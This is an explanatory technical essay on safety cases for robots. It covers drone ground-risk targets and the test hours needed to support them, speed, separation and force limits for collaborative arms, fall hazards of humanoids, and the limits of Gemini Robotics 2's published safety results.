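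EASA uses "loss of control" broadly. The term covers any situation that the crew's contingency procedures can't handle and any unplanned termination of a flight, even inside the permitted area. A drone that comes down by emergency parachute in an empty field therefore counts as a loss of control, even though it hurts nobody.

JARUS chose the target for R, 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour, so that drones would pose no greater risk to bystanders than crewed aviation does. This target, like the careful-driver benchmark in the UN rules, is set by comparison with existing practice. Mid-air collisions have separate targets: one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

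As an illustration, suppose a drone flies over an area with 500 people per square kilometre, a crash affects 60 square metres, and every hit is fatal. There are 0.0005 people per square metre, so a crash kills 0.03 people on average. The permitted rate of loss is:

λ = 10⁻⁶ / (0.0005 × 60 × 1) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is about one loss in 30,000 hours. If the operator moves the drone to a suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the permitted rate falls to one loss in 300,000 hours. A record that supported the claim over the first area may not support it over the suburb, even though the drone is no less reliable.

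The operator could make the drone more reliable, route it around the suburb, or fit a parachute. If the parachute reduced the chance that a hit is fatal from 1 to 0.1, the permitted rate would return to one loss in 30,000 hours.

The same reasoning applies to a warehouse cart. Suppose someone is in the cart's path 1 per cent of the time at night and 10 per cent by day. If the firm moves the cart to the day shift and wants to keep the same risk of injury, the brakes can fail only one-tenth as often.

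SORA's tables are coarser than this calculation. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper in the document register of Transpordiamet, the Estonian transport authority, uses 10^−SAIL losses per hour as the permitted rate, so SAIL II allows one loss in 100 hours. If the illustrative drone belongs in the 3-metre column, has no parachute and flies where air risk is low, it would be at SAIL IV where the population density is 499 people per square kilometre and at SAIL V where it is 500. The permitted rate would drop from one loss in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, while the direct calculation gives about one in 30,000 for both densities. EASA warns that SAIL is not a quantitative measure, so an operator near a boundary should do the calculation as well as looking up the class.

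### Why testing needs so many hours

Flying a drone for 30,000 hours without a loss isn't enough for an operator to show that it meets a required rate of no more than one loss per 30,000 hours. A drone with a true rate of exactly one loss per 30,000 hours would have a 37 per cent chance of the same result.

To find how many hours are enough, assume that losses happen independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of having none in n hours is e^(−λn). A 95 per cent confidence limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

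e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record of n hours without a loss would be unlikely. For the illustrative drone, 3/n must be no more than 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the record must cover about 90,000 hours without a loss. One drone flying eight hours a day would take 31 years to reach that total. Over the suburb, the record would have to cover 900,000 hours.

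The test also fails many drones that are reliable enough. A drone ten times as reliable as required still has about a one in four chance of at least one loss in 90,000 hours. After one loss, supporting the same rate by the same method takes about 142,000 hours in total.

EASA uses the rule for lower-risk flights. It accepts 30 failure-free hours at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III, which correspond to limits of one loss per 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. From SAIL IV up, it does not consider this kind of testing feasible.

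The test hours must also cover the full range of conditions in which the operator intends to fly, including the limits, and use the same procedures, crew training and maintenance instructions as the real operation.

An operator can also build up hours in service. In EASA's example, an operator with a SAIL II authorisation flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss, it could be allowed to fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000, if everything else stays the same. It must also show that the denser area brings no new hazards, such as tall buildings that block the radio link, or that it has dealt with them.

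For a drone that needs a much lower failure rate, the claim has to rest mainly on evidence about the design. Suppose a drone has two flight computers, either of which can land it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. About 3,000 hours of testing could support that figure for each computer, but testing the pair together to show one joint failure in a million hours would take 3 million hours. Before combining the two rates, engineers must rule out a shared cause of failure, as with the warehouse arm's safeguards.

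### Where the calculation can mislead

The population figure is often the weakest input. EASA notes that maps based on census data typically treat commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated, even if they are crowded for part of the day. According to its guidelines, EASA's shared maps give a single density for each area, and figures that vary with time are only a possible later addition. If a business park has 40 people per square kilometre on the map but 4,000 at noon on a weekday, the calculation permits 100 times too many losses for a lunchtime flight.

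Operators have also disagreed with how the method treats routes that cross both sparsely and densely populated land. Suppose a drone flies 9 kilometres over fields with 5 people per square kilometre and 1 kilometre over a village with 5,000 people per square kilometre. The average density along the route is about 505, which would permit roughly one loss in 30,000 hours. SORA requires the operator to use the village's density, which permits one in 300,000.

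The average density gives the correct total number of expected deaths if the drone flies at a steady speed, but nearly all of those deaths would be in the village. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the engineering consultancy Egis, reports that Annex F rejects the average because it suits crewed aviation, where the same passengers bear the risk for the whole flight. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* avoids choosing a single density by calculating the rate of expected deaths almost continuously along the route. An operator could use such a calculation to find the kilometre that causes most of the risk and fly around it.

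The crash area is also disputed. SORA models it on a fixed-wing aircraft because, according to EASA guidelines, that kind of impact affects a larger area and so gives a more cautious result. EASA published a commenter's objection that the guidance might still not be cautious enough, since SORA counts human error and bad weather among the causes of a loss of control. By contrast, Shelley objects in *Ground Risk Model for UAVs* that SORA's ground risk keeps rising even when the probability of a death does not.

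Software updates cause a different problem, because the 3/n rule assumes that the drone doesn't change during the test. Suppose a company flies 20 drones for eight hours a day and updates their software every 90 days. Each version accumulates 14,400 flight hours. Even if no drone crashes, that supports a limit of only about one loss in 4,800 hours, while the illustrative drone needs one in 30,000.

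EASA lets an operator keep the earlier hours if the designer confirms that the differences don't undermine the evidence. That is reasonable for a new map display on the pilot's screen, but much harder to justify for a retrained model that steers the drone, because the designer can't list every situation in which the new version will behave differently. The designer could make such updates easier by giving the drone a separate, unchanging system that ends the flight at the boundary. Evidence about that system would still apply after the update, but evidence about how often the drone needs it would not.

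Learned behaviour also makes an hourly rate hard to interpret. Suppose a drone uses a learned detector to avoid power lines and misses 1 line in 5,000. On a route that crosses one line every ten hours, it hits a line about once in 50,000 hours, which is within the illustrative limit. On a route that crosses two lines an hour, it hits one about every 2,500 hours. Both routes could have the same population density, so the claim also has to state how often the drone will encounter power lines.

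Even the figure of 1 in 5,000 may be an average over conditions in which the detector performs very differently. It might detect every line on a cloudy day and miss every line with a low sun behind it. More hours of cloudy flying would then lower the measured failure rate without making a flight on a clear winter morning any safer. The developer would have to search for such conditions deliberately, then either test the detector in each of them or forbid the drone to fly in them.

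### A fixed target or "as low as reasonably practicable"

A fixed target gives a drone's operator no reason to reduce the risk further once the drone meets it. The main alternative is to require that the risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", which is part of the criterion for the pond robot. In British law, this means that whoever creates a risk must adopt each further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

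Suppose a drone causes 0.5 expected deaths per million flight hours, half the permitted rate, and flies for 5,000 hours before the operator scraps it. Over its life, it would cause 0.0025 expected deaths. A parachute that removes 90 per cent of the risk would prevent 0.00225 of them, a benefit worth £4,500 if preventing one death is worth £2 million. The operator can leave the parachute off under the fixed target. Under the other test, the operator would have to fit a £500 parachute, but could probably refuse a £100,000 backup system that reduced the risk by the same amount.

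The two tests also have different effects as a fleet grows. A national fleet that flies 5 million hours a year could meet the hourly target and still kill nearly five people annually, and doubling the fleet could double the deaths. Under the reasonably practicable test, a larger fleet can justify more safety work because the cost is spread over more drones. A £1 million software improvement costs £100,000 per drone in a fleet of ten and £100 per drone in a fleet of 10,000.

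However, an operator can't calculate a required failure rate from "as low as reasonably practicable" alone. If every safety measure is expensive, the test could permit a very dangerous drone. It also relies on cost estimates from the company that would have to pay for the measures. The pond robot's criterion adds a requirement that the risk be tolerable, and a drone operator could do the same. The operator's claim would set a limit of one loss of control in 30,000 hours, and its safety case would list each further measure it had rejected, with the cost and expected benefit. An assessor could then check those costs and benefits, and reopen the decision if the parachute became cheaper or the fleet grew.

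## Industrial arms and humanoids: force limits and safe stopping

An arm that packs boxes beside a worker has someone within reach for the whole shift, so its operator can't reduce the risk by working where few people are, as a drone's operator can. Its deployment claim therefore depends on physical limits, mainly how close a person may come while the arm is moving and how hard the arm may hit them. Engineers can calculate both limits, which depend on the tool, the load and the position of the nearest wall.

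### Why the claim covers the whole application

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as a product. ISO (2025) classes the robot as "partly completed machinery", since an arm with no tool or task can't do work. Part 2 covers the finished application, which includes the arm, its tool, the objects it handles, its task program and the equipment around it.

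BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". According to its introduction, engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. The introduction contrasts handling a small hot bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues. If a firm moves an arm from tissues to bolts, the arm's documents stay the same, but a previously harmless touch could now burn someone. The layout also matters, because a bump that would push a worker back a step in open space can crush someone standing against a shelf.

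According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the previous edition, from 2011, covered the robot and its tool but only implied that it also covered the parts, the intended use and the safeguards.

Part 2 applies to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it assumes the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare and consumer products. A firm with a sound case for an arm in a parts factory can't reuse that case for the same arm in a hospital ward, where the person beside the arm may be frail or asleep.

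### What a certificate for an arm covers

In February 2026 the Californian company Mantis Robotics announced a certificate for a fast arm that works without a fence. The headline, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), refers to ISO 10218 as a whole, but the text specifies Part 1. The certificate also covers ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of a control system that perform safety functions. A Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS issued the certificate.

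The MR-1 can carry 5 kilograms, reach 0.9 metres and move at up to 10 metres per second. It has 47 safety functions, and its built-in sensors detect moving objects so that it can slow down near people. The certificate is useful evidence because an outside body has examined the arm against the standards, which gives the buyer a starting point.

However, a Part 1 certificate can't cover a gripper that the buyer hasn't chosen yet. Mantis describes the arm as "safe-out-of-the-box", but the certificate would stay valid even if the buyer fitted a blade. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a maximum-force test for some arms among the changes to Part 1. This test has a similar limit, because it gives the buyer the arm's maximum force but doesn't show where that force will be applied or through what tool.

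The buyer also needs figures that the announcement doesn't give, such as the sensors' range and the arm's stopping time. At 10 metres per second, the arm's tip travels 1 metre, more than the arm's whole reach, during a delay of 0.1 seconds. The arm must therefore slow down well before anyone gets close to it. Part 2 covers whether it does so at a particular bench.

### How far away the person must be

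One way to protect a worker is to stop the arm before they can touch it, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. The minimum distance between them is:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, worked this out for a KUKA iiwa arm moving at 1 metre per second:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.53 s = 0.85 m |
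| S_r | How far the arm travels before it starts braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the arm travels while braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.43 s = 0.22 m |
| C | How far a body part can get into the monitored area undetected | 0 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0 m |
| Z_r | Error in the arm's measured position | 0.0001 m |
| S | Minimum distance | 1.17 m |

The person's walking accounts for almost three-quarters of the distance, so stopping the arm quickly matters more than moving it slowly. Each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.26 metres, because the person covers 0.16 metres and the arm another 0.10. The distance therefore has to allow for delays longer than the average. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the functional-safety standards require the distances to reflect worst-case computing times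 and hardware faults.

Two entries in the table make the distance shorter. Svarny and colleagues used the arm's average speed during braking, which they acknowledge departs slightly from the very conservative official method. With the full speed, the distance is 1.38 metres. They also entered zero for the error in the person's position because they allowed for body size separately. With that allowance, the distance from the tip of the arm was 1.28 metres for a worker's nose and 1.33 metres for a wrist.

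The walking speed is also an assumption. A person running at 3 metres per second needs a gap of 1.91 metres, so the claim should either use a higher speed or be supported by evidence that nobody runs near the bench.

### How fast the arm may touch someone

Many jobs need the worker closer than that, for example to hand parts to the arm. The alternative is to allow only gentle contact, which engineers call power and force limiting. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that Part 2 now includes them unchanged, and reconstructs how a force limit becomes a speed limit.

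They model the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents soft tissue. The arm hits the body part at speed v, and the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its peak, and the spring has absorbed an energy of ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the arm's effective mass m_r and the body part's effective mass m_h:

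μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

A spring of stiffness k stores F²/(2k) when the force on it is F. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the permitted F:

v = F / √(μk)

Svarny and colleagues applied this to a blow to the chest. The moving parts of their arm weigh 23.9 kilograms. The specification adds any load to half of that weight, so m_r is 11.95 kilograms with no load. The chest counts as 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, which makes μ 9.2 kilograms. The specification permits a pressure of 240 newtons per square centimetre in a brief impact. Over a contact area of 1 square centimetre, the force limit F is therefore 240 newtons and the speed limit v is 0.50 metres per second. They ran the arm at 0.42 metres per second to leave a margin below that limit.

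Changing the application changes the answer, even though the arm is the same:

| Situation | Highest contact speed |
|---|---|
| Blunt tool, 1 cm² of contact, worker free to move | 0.50 m/s |
| Sharper tool, 0.25 cm² of contact | 0.13 m/s |
| Blunt tool, arm carrying a 7 kg load | 0.42 m/s |
| Worker's back against a wall, limit for a brief impact | 0.44 m/s |
| Worker's back against a wall, limit for sustained pressure | 0.22 m/s |

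The sharper tool has a quarter of the contact area, so it can apply only a quarter of the force at the same pressure, which reduces the permitted speed by three-quarters. With a knife edge, the permitted speed would be too low for useful work, and the firm would need a guard or a different tool. A blunter tool allows a higher speed, but only until the specification's separate limit on total force applies.

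The two rows about the wall depend on how the specification is interpreted. A trapped worker can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body part as infinitely heavy, which the specification doesn't do explicitly. The permitted force in a brief impact is at least twice the limit for sustained pressure, and an impact against a wall can turn into sustained pressure. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of the specification, sets out four ways to assess a moving impact on a trapped body part. Two careful engineers could therefore approve speeds that differ by a factor of two, so the safety case has to state which interpretation it uses.

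Hands are the body parts most likely to get caught. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits for the back of the hand as 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 newtons after that. For a trapped hand, these limits allow a top speed of 0.16 metres per second for the iiwa and 0.13 for the UR10e, a heavier arm. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of Part 2 treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. That is well above both figures, so a firm whose bench could trap a hand should calculate the safe speed for its own arm rather than rely on the general one.

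Zanella and colleagues point out that the half-mass rule is often too cautious, but in some postures the arm's effective mass is greater than the rule assumes, which makes the calculated speed too high. Engineers should therefore also measure the force at the real bench with the real tool.

The limits on force come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person felt pain. The specification says that the data are limited and may need revision. The data support a claim that contact will seldom hurt a healthy adult, which is weaker than a claim that it will never injure anyone. The specification also does not allow a moving arm to touch the head, so no speed from the formula is acceptable for head contact.

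For a packing bench, a subclaim about bodily contact might read:

*With this gripper and boxes of up to 2 kilograms, contact with a worker's hands, arms or chest stays within the force and pressure limits of ISO 10218-2, even if the arm traps a hand against the bench. The arm stops before it can touch anyone's head.*

### Keeping the limits when something fails

A speed limit is useful only if the equipment that enforces it works when somebody needs it. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning faults that stop the function from acting when it should. IBF Solutions lists default levels from ISO 10218-2, which the table combines with the failure rates from ISO 13849-1:

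| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, which a person triggers | PL c | Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Protective stop, which a scanner or gate triggers | PL d | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| Reduced speed of at most 0.25 m/s | PL d | Below 10⁻⁶ |

The emergency stop can have a lower level than the protective stop because it is a backup that works only if someone presses the button, while the protective stop has to work even when nobody has noticed the danger.

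The level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the switch that cuts the motor's power. Wiring a PL d scanner to an ordinary relay therefore doesn't make the stop function PL d. The standard also sets design requirements, such as backup channels and automatic fault checks, so a manufacturer can't claim a level from a calculated failure rate alone.

Even PL d leaves some risk across a large fleet. If 500 arms each run for 6,000 hours a year, up to 3 protective stops a year could fail dangerously. Each failure would hurt someone only if the arm needed to stop before the fault was detected. A performance level also does not measure whether the setting is right. If an engineer enters 0.5 metres per second where the tool requires 0.13, a PL d speed limiter will reliably enforce the 0.5 limit.

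These levels are the main reason for keeping protective functions separate from a learned controller. The learned model outputs movement commands, and a separate safety controller with its own sensors controls whether the arm carries them out. If the model commands 0.8 metres per second while a worker is reaching in, the safety controller slows or stops the arm. Engineers therefore don't have to predict the model's commands. The pond robot's whiskers likewise work without its image classifier.

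The corresponding fault-containment subclaim might read:

*No output or failure of the learned controller, its computer or its network connection can raise the arm's speed or force above the stated limits, or prevent the arm from stopping.*

To test the separation between the two controllers, engineers can freeze the model mid-movement, send the arm the largest possible commands and pull out cables, then measure what the arm does. They also need to look for hidden connections. If the model's computer can rewrite the speed limit over the network, or both controllers rely on one camera, the controllers are not separate, even if the design diagram shows them that way.

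A separate controller that limits speed and force doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An arm can stay within those limits while it balances a heavy box on the edge of a shelf, and the box may fall on someone an hour later. The controller has no information about where the box is, so the firm still needs evidence about the model's behaviour for hazards like this.

### Whether learned perception can carry a safety function

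Most certified sensors can detect something entering a zone but can't identify it. Force limits differ between parts of the body, and the head requires a complete stop, so only a system that can tell a head from a hand can apply the limits precisely. Learned vision can make that distinction, which is the main argument for relying on it for safety.

Svarny and colleagues tested a system that uses a depth camera and a neural network to locate points on a person's body, such as the nose and wrists, and measures the distance from each point to the moving parts of the arm. The system required a separation of only 1.17 metres, before any allowance for body size. An ordinary zone around the arm's base has to include the arm's full reach, so its edge is 1.97 metres away before the same allowance. In a mock packing task, the fastest arrangement that used the safeguards slowed the arm when any part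 of a person came near and stopped it only for the head.

This also has a safety benefit, because staff are tempted to disable a scanner that keeps stopping the arm unnecessarily. Suppliers are already working on products. Mint's report from a 2026 automation conference in Chicago describes an Nvidia safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. The chief executive of Fort Robotics, which makes safety controllers, told the paper that data about a person's location and pose must be reliable enough for a robot to base safety decisions on it.

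The argument against such a system is that it is hard to show it is reliable enough. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule used for drones, supporting that rate by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one camera. A learned detector's misses can also cluster in particular conditions, such as low sun in the drone example, and a second camera running the same network would probably miss the same worker.

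In their experiment, Svarny and colleagues discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.6, a threshold they found by running the network on a scene with nobody in it. This is a good way to reduce false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often the network misses a real person. They say that their system is not safety-rated and that objects blocking the camera's view could make it misjudge the distance. Michael Bearman takes the stronger position in the title of his EHS Today article, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026).

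The answer should depend on what happens when the learned system is wrong. If the system can only make the arm slow down earlier than the certified scanner would, the scanner still protects anyone the system misses. In that case the system doesn't need PL d, and the firm can use it now. But if the system lets the arm keep moving when the scanner alone would stop it, the system is performing the safety function, whatever the supplier calls it. The fastest arrangement in the experiment worked this way, so the arm could have hit a worker's head at 0.42 metres per second if the network had failed to detect it.

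A firm can get part of the same benefit without relying on a neural network. For example, a certified scanner could slow the arm to a safe contact speed when anyone approaches, and a fixed limit on the arm's height could keep it below the workers' heads. That won't suit every job, particularly one where workers bend over the bench.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

All of the stops described so far rely on the robot being safe once it has stopped. When an industrial arm loses power, brakes clamp its joints and it stays where it is, but a humanoid on two legs falls over.

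Machinery engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a halt and leaves the power on. Categories 0 and 1 both make a standing humanoid fall unless it can first sit or lie down. Category 2 keeps it standing but relies on the balance software, which may be what has failed. In the worst case, the robot falls on a worker who pressed the emergency stop because it was too close.

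The energy of the fall is E = mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is gravity and h is how far its centre of mass drops. For an 80-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres:

E = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 joules

The chest in the earlier example can absorb F²/(2k), or about 1.15 joules, before the pressure exceeds the limit. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot itself, but 1 per cent of it would still be six times what the chest can absorb. The head of a 1.8-metre robot that topples like a rigid pole hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. Software limits on walking speed or arm force would not reduce this impact, because its energy comes from gravity.

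David Brandt, chief technology officer of the arm maker Universal Robots, points out that a power cut, a defect or a software error can each make a humanoid fall. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, he adds that a robot's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. For example, if a humanoid has 30 joints and each fails once in 30,000 hours, some joint fails every 1,000 hours on average. Brandt's company sells machines that compete with humanoids, and many joint failures wouldn't cause a fall, but he is right that a balancing robot has more ways to become dangerous than an arm bolted to a bench.

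### Collapse, wheels or a cage

Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no case in which one of their robots had seriously hurt or killed someone. This is weak evidence of safety because few of the robots work close to people so far. The makers are also pursuing different safety solutions.

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot called 4NE1 that weighs 80 kilograms. According to its founder, if the robot detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This reduces the area in which someone could be hurt, perhaps from a circle whose radius is the robot's height to the floor just around its feet. The fall still releases 700 joules. If the joints resisted the fall and absorbed 80 per cent of that energy, 140 joules would remain, which is still far too much for someone's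 foot.

A controlled collapse also has to work despite the fault that caused it. The firm should test it by cutting the power in mid-step, locking one knee and putting a heavy box in the robot's hands, then repeat the tests on a slope. A collapse that needs battery power would fail if that power were lost. Attempts to recover balance need their own tests, because a robot taking a quick step may step on someone.

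Other makers avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall", which can only be true within limits on load, reach, slope and braking. A wheeled robot begins to tip forward when its deceleration exceeds g × b / h, where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of its centre of mass.

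With b at 0.3 metres and h at 0.4, the robot can brake at up to 7.4 metres per second squared without tipping. If it lifts a heavy box to a high shelf and h rises to 0.9, it can brake at only 3.3. The firm therefore has to make the robot drive more slowly with its arms raised, or a hard stop meant to protect a person in front could tip the robot onto them. Within such limits, a wheeled robot can lose power and stay upright, which makes a claim about it much easier to support than one about a robot on legs.

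Agility, an Oregon company, physically separates its humanoids from people by running them inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The main subclaim is that nobody is inside while the robots can move, and the firm can support it with a certified gate switch and evidence that the panels can withstand a falling robot. The claim doesn't depend on how the robots balance or what their software does. For the claim to hold, the firm also needs a procedure for the technician who goes in to lift a fallen robot, since the cage no longer protects that person.

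A humanoid in a cage can't work alongside people, which is much of the reason for building one. But a cage is the only one of these approaches for legged robots that a firm could support in 2026 with methods industry already knows well. Wheels are the better choice for jobs near people on a flat floor. Controlled collapse could eventually allow legged robots to work in the open, but a founder's description isn't evidence that it works.

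### The standard for balancing robots

None of the existing standards deals properly with a robot that falls when it loses power. According to BSI's summary of the proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

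The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including those with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO chose balance as the test partly because, as a standards official told ZDNet Korea (2026), companies find it hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid.

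The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also leaves out robots whose travel a human operator controls entirely. ISO says a separate draft covers wheeled robots that stay upright without power.

ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, which would put publication around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By mid-2026 they had produced a committee draft, which could still change substantially as national bodies reviewed it. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

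Part 1 of the ISO standard covers only the robot, and ISO plans to develop a Part 2 on applications separately. A maker could therefore have a certificate for its humanoid in 2028 while the warehouse that buys it still has no standard for the aisles, loads and people around the robot. Until then, a firm that wants to use the robot has to make its own argument about falls, and it can't support its claim by citing a draft standard.

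### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025). The case concerns how Figure handled evidence about impact forces. Gruendel alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025 because he had warned its executives that the robots could seriously injure people.

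Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post about the complaint, reports Gruendel's claim that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull. Gruendel also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He further alleges that, in the same month it closed a large funding round, the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors.

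Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*. There appears to have been no reported ruling on the allegations and no settlement by early October 2026, so they remain unproven.

Even if the force measurements are accurate, they don't establish how dangerous the robot would be at work. Many industrial arms that can break bones operate safely behind fences. The danger depends on whether anything independent of the learned controller would limit the force near a person. For example, a robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms that hits someone's chest at 3 metres per second produces a force of about 1,000 newtons, four times the 240 newtons permitted over 1 square centimetre. A safety controller that limited the arm to 0.7 metres per second would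 keep the force just within that limit.

The alleged damage to the refrigerator would be more revealing than the force tests because it would have happened during a malfunction. If a fault can make the arm hit that hard, the fault-containment subclaim is false for that robot, however gentle its normal movements are. An assessor would need the speed, contact area, software version and a record of which safety limits were active at impact to judge this.

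## One learned model on several robots: versions and changes

An assessor judging the malfunction that Gruendel alleges at Figure would need to know which software the robot was running. The name of a learned model isn't enough to identify that software, partly because developers now put one model on several machines. On 30 July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, and reported results for a single checkpoint on a humanoid with two kinds of hand and on a two-armed robot with grippers. A firm that owns all three configurations might hope one safety argument would cover them.

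### What Google tested

Gemini Robotics 2 is also the name of a model family. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced three models. The action model controls the robot's movements. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), talks to people, splits a job into steps and sends each step to an action model. On-Device 2 is a smaller action model that runs on the robot without a network connection.

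Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post, copies out the success rates that Google published for the action model:

| Body | Tasks and success rates |
|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf 76.3%, from a table 68.4%, from the floor 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb 92%, tie a trash bag 44%, close a ziplock bag 40%, screw in a bulb 36%, use a dustpan 32% |
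| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion 89.6%, sorting tools into kits 78.9%, general pick and place 74.2% |

These are the developer's own figures, and humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that no independent results came with them. They also don't show how much the robot's body affects the results, because no task appears in two rows. The gap between 36 per cent for the bulb and 89.6 per cent for insertion could come from the hands, the task or both.

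The samples may also be small. Every rate for the SharpaWave hands is a multiple of 4 per cent, which would fit 25 trials per task. If there were 25 trials, nine successes with the bulb are consistent with a true rate of about 20 to 56 per cent.

The published safety scores are for the planner, ER 2. It scored 97.9 per cent on a benchmark of following safety instructions, compared with 47.2 per cent for its predecessor, ER 1.6. It scored 93.0 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether the model notices a person within a metre, compared with 51.1 per cent for ER 1.6. Hansen and Xu (2026) also report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear.

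That is a large improvement, but it falls far short of what a protective stop requires. If half of the 7 per cent of wrong answers were missed people, and people approached the robot ten times an hour, the model would miss someone about every three hours. A PL d stop must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The model can also restart the robot automatically, and the claim would have to state that authority.

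Timing is also a problem because the planner's streaming version accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo. For the arm in the earlier separation calculation, each 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.26 metres to the minimum distance, so waiting up to a second for the next image could add as much as 2.6 metres.

### What the deployer has to add

*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the smaller action model, recommends several layers of protection around the model. A reasoning model should handle "semantic" safety, meaning dangers that depend on what things are, such as putting a hot pan on a plastic tray. Ordinary low-level controllers should handle collision avoidance, balance and force. The robot also needs safety functions specific to its hardware.

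The card puts mobile platforms and whole-body control outside the model's current scope, because the developers evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots. A firm that uses the model on a robot with a wheeled base therefore can't use the card as evidence that the robot won't drive into someone. The card mentions the developers tracked collision rates on specific robots, but it gives no figures.

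The planner's terms are stricter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could reasonably be expected to cause injury or property damage. A robot working beside people fits that description unless something other than the planner prevents the injury. If a firm relied on the planner to stop the robot for people, its human-interaction subclaim would depend on a use that the planner's maker forbids.

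Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the previous generation of models, also says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that the company hasn't tested its models on every robot. Google's developer instructions, *Gemini Robotics ER*, make the user responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe.

Google is partly protecting itself here, but it also can't know which gripper the buyer will fit or how close the nearest worker will stand. Its position is much like that of the arm maker whose certificate covers the arm but not the packing bench.

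### Why a checkpoint name is not a version

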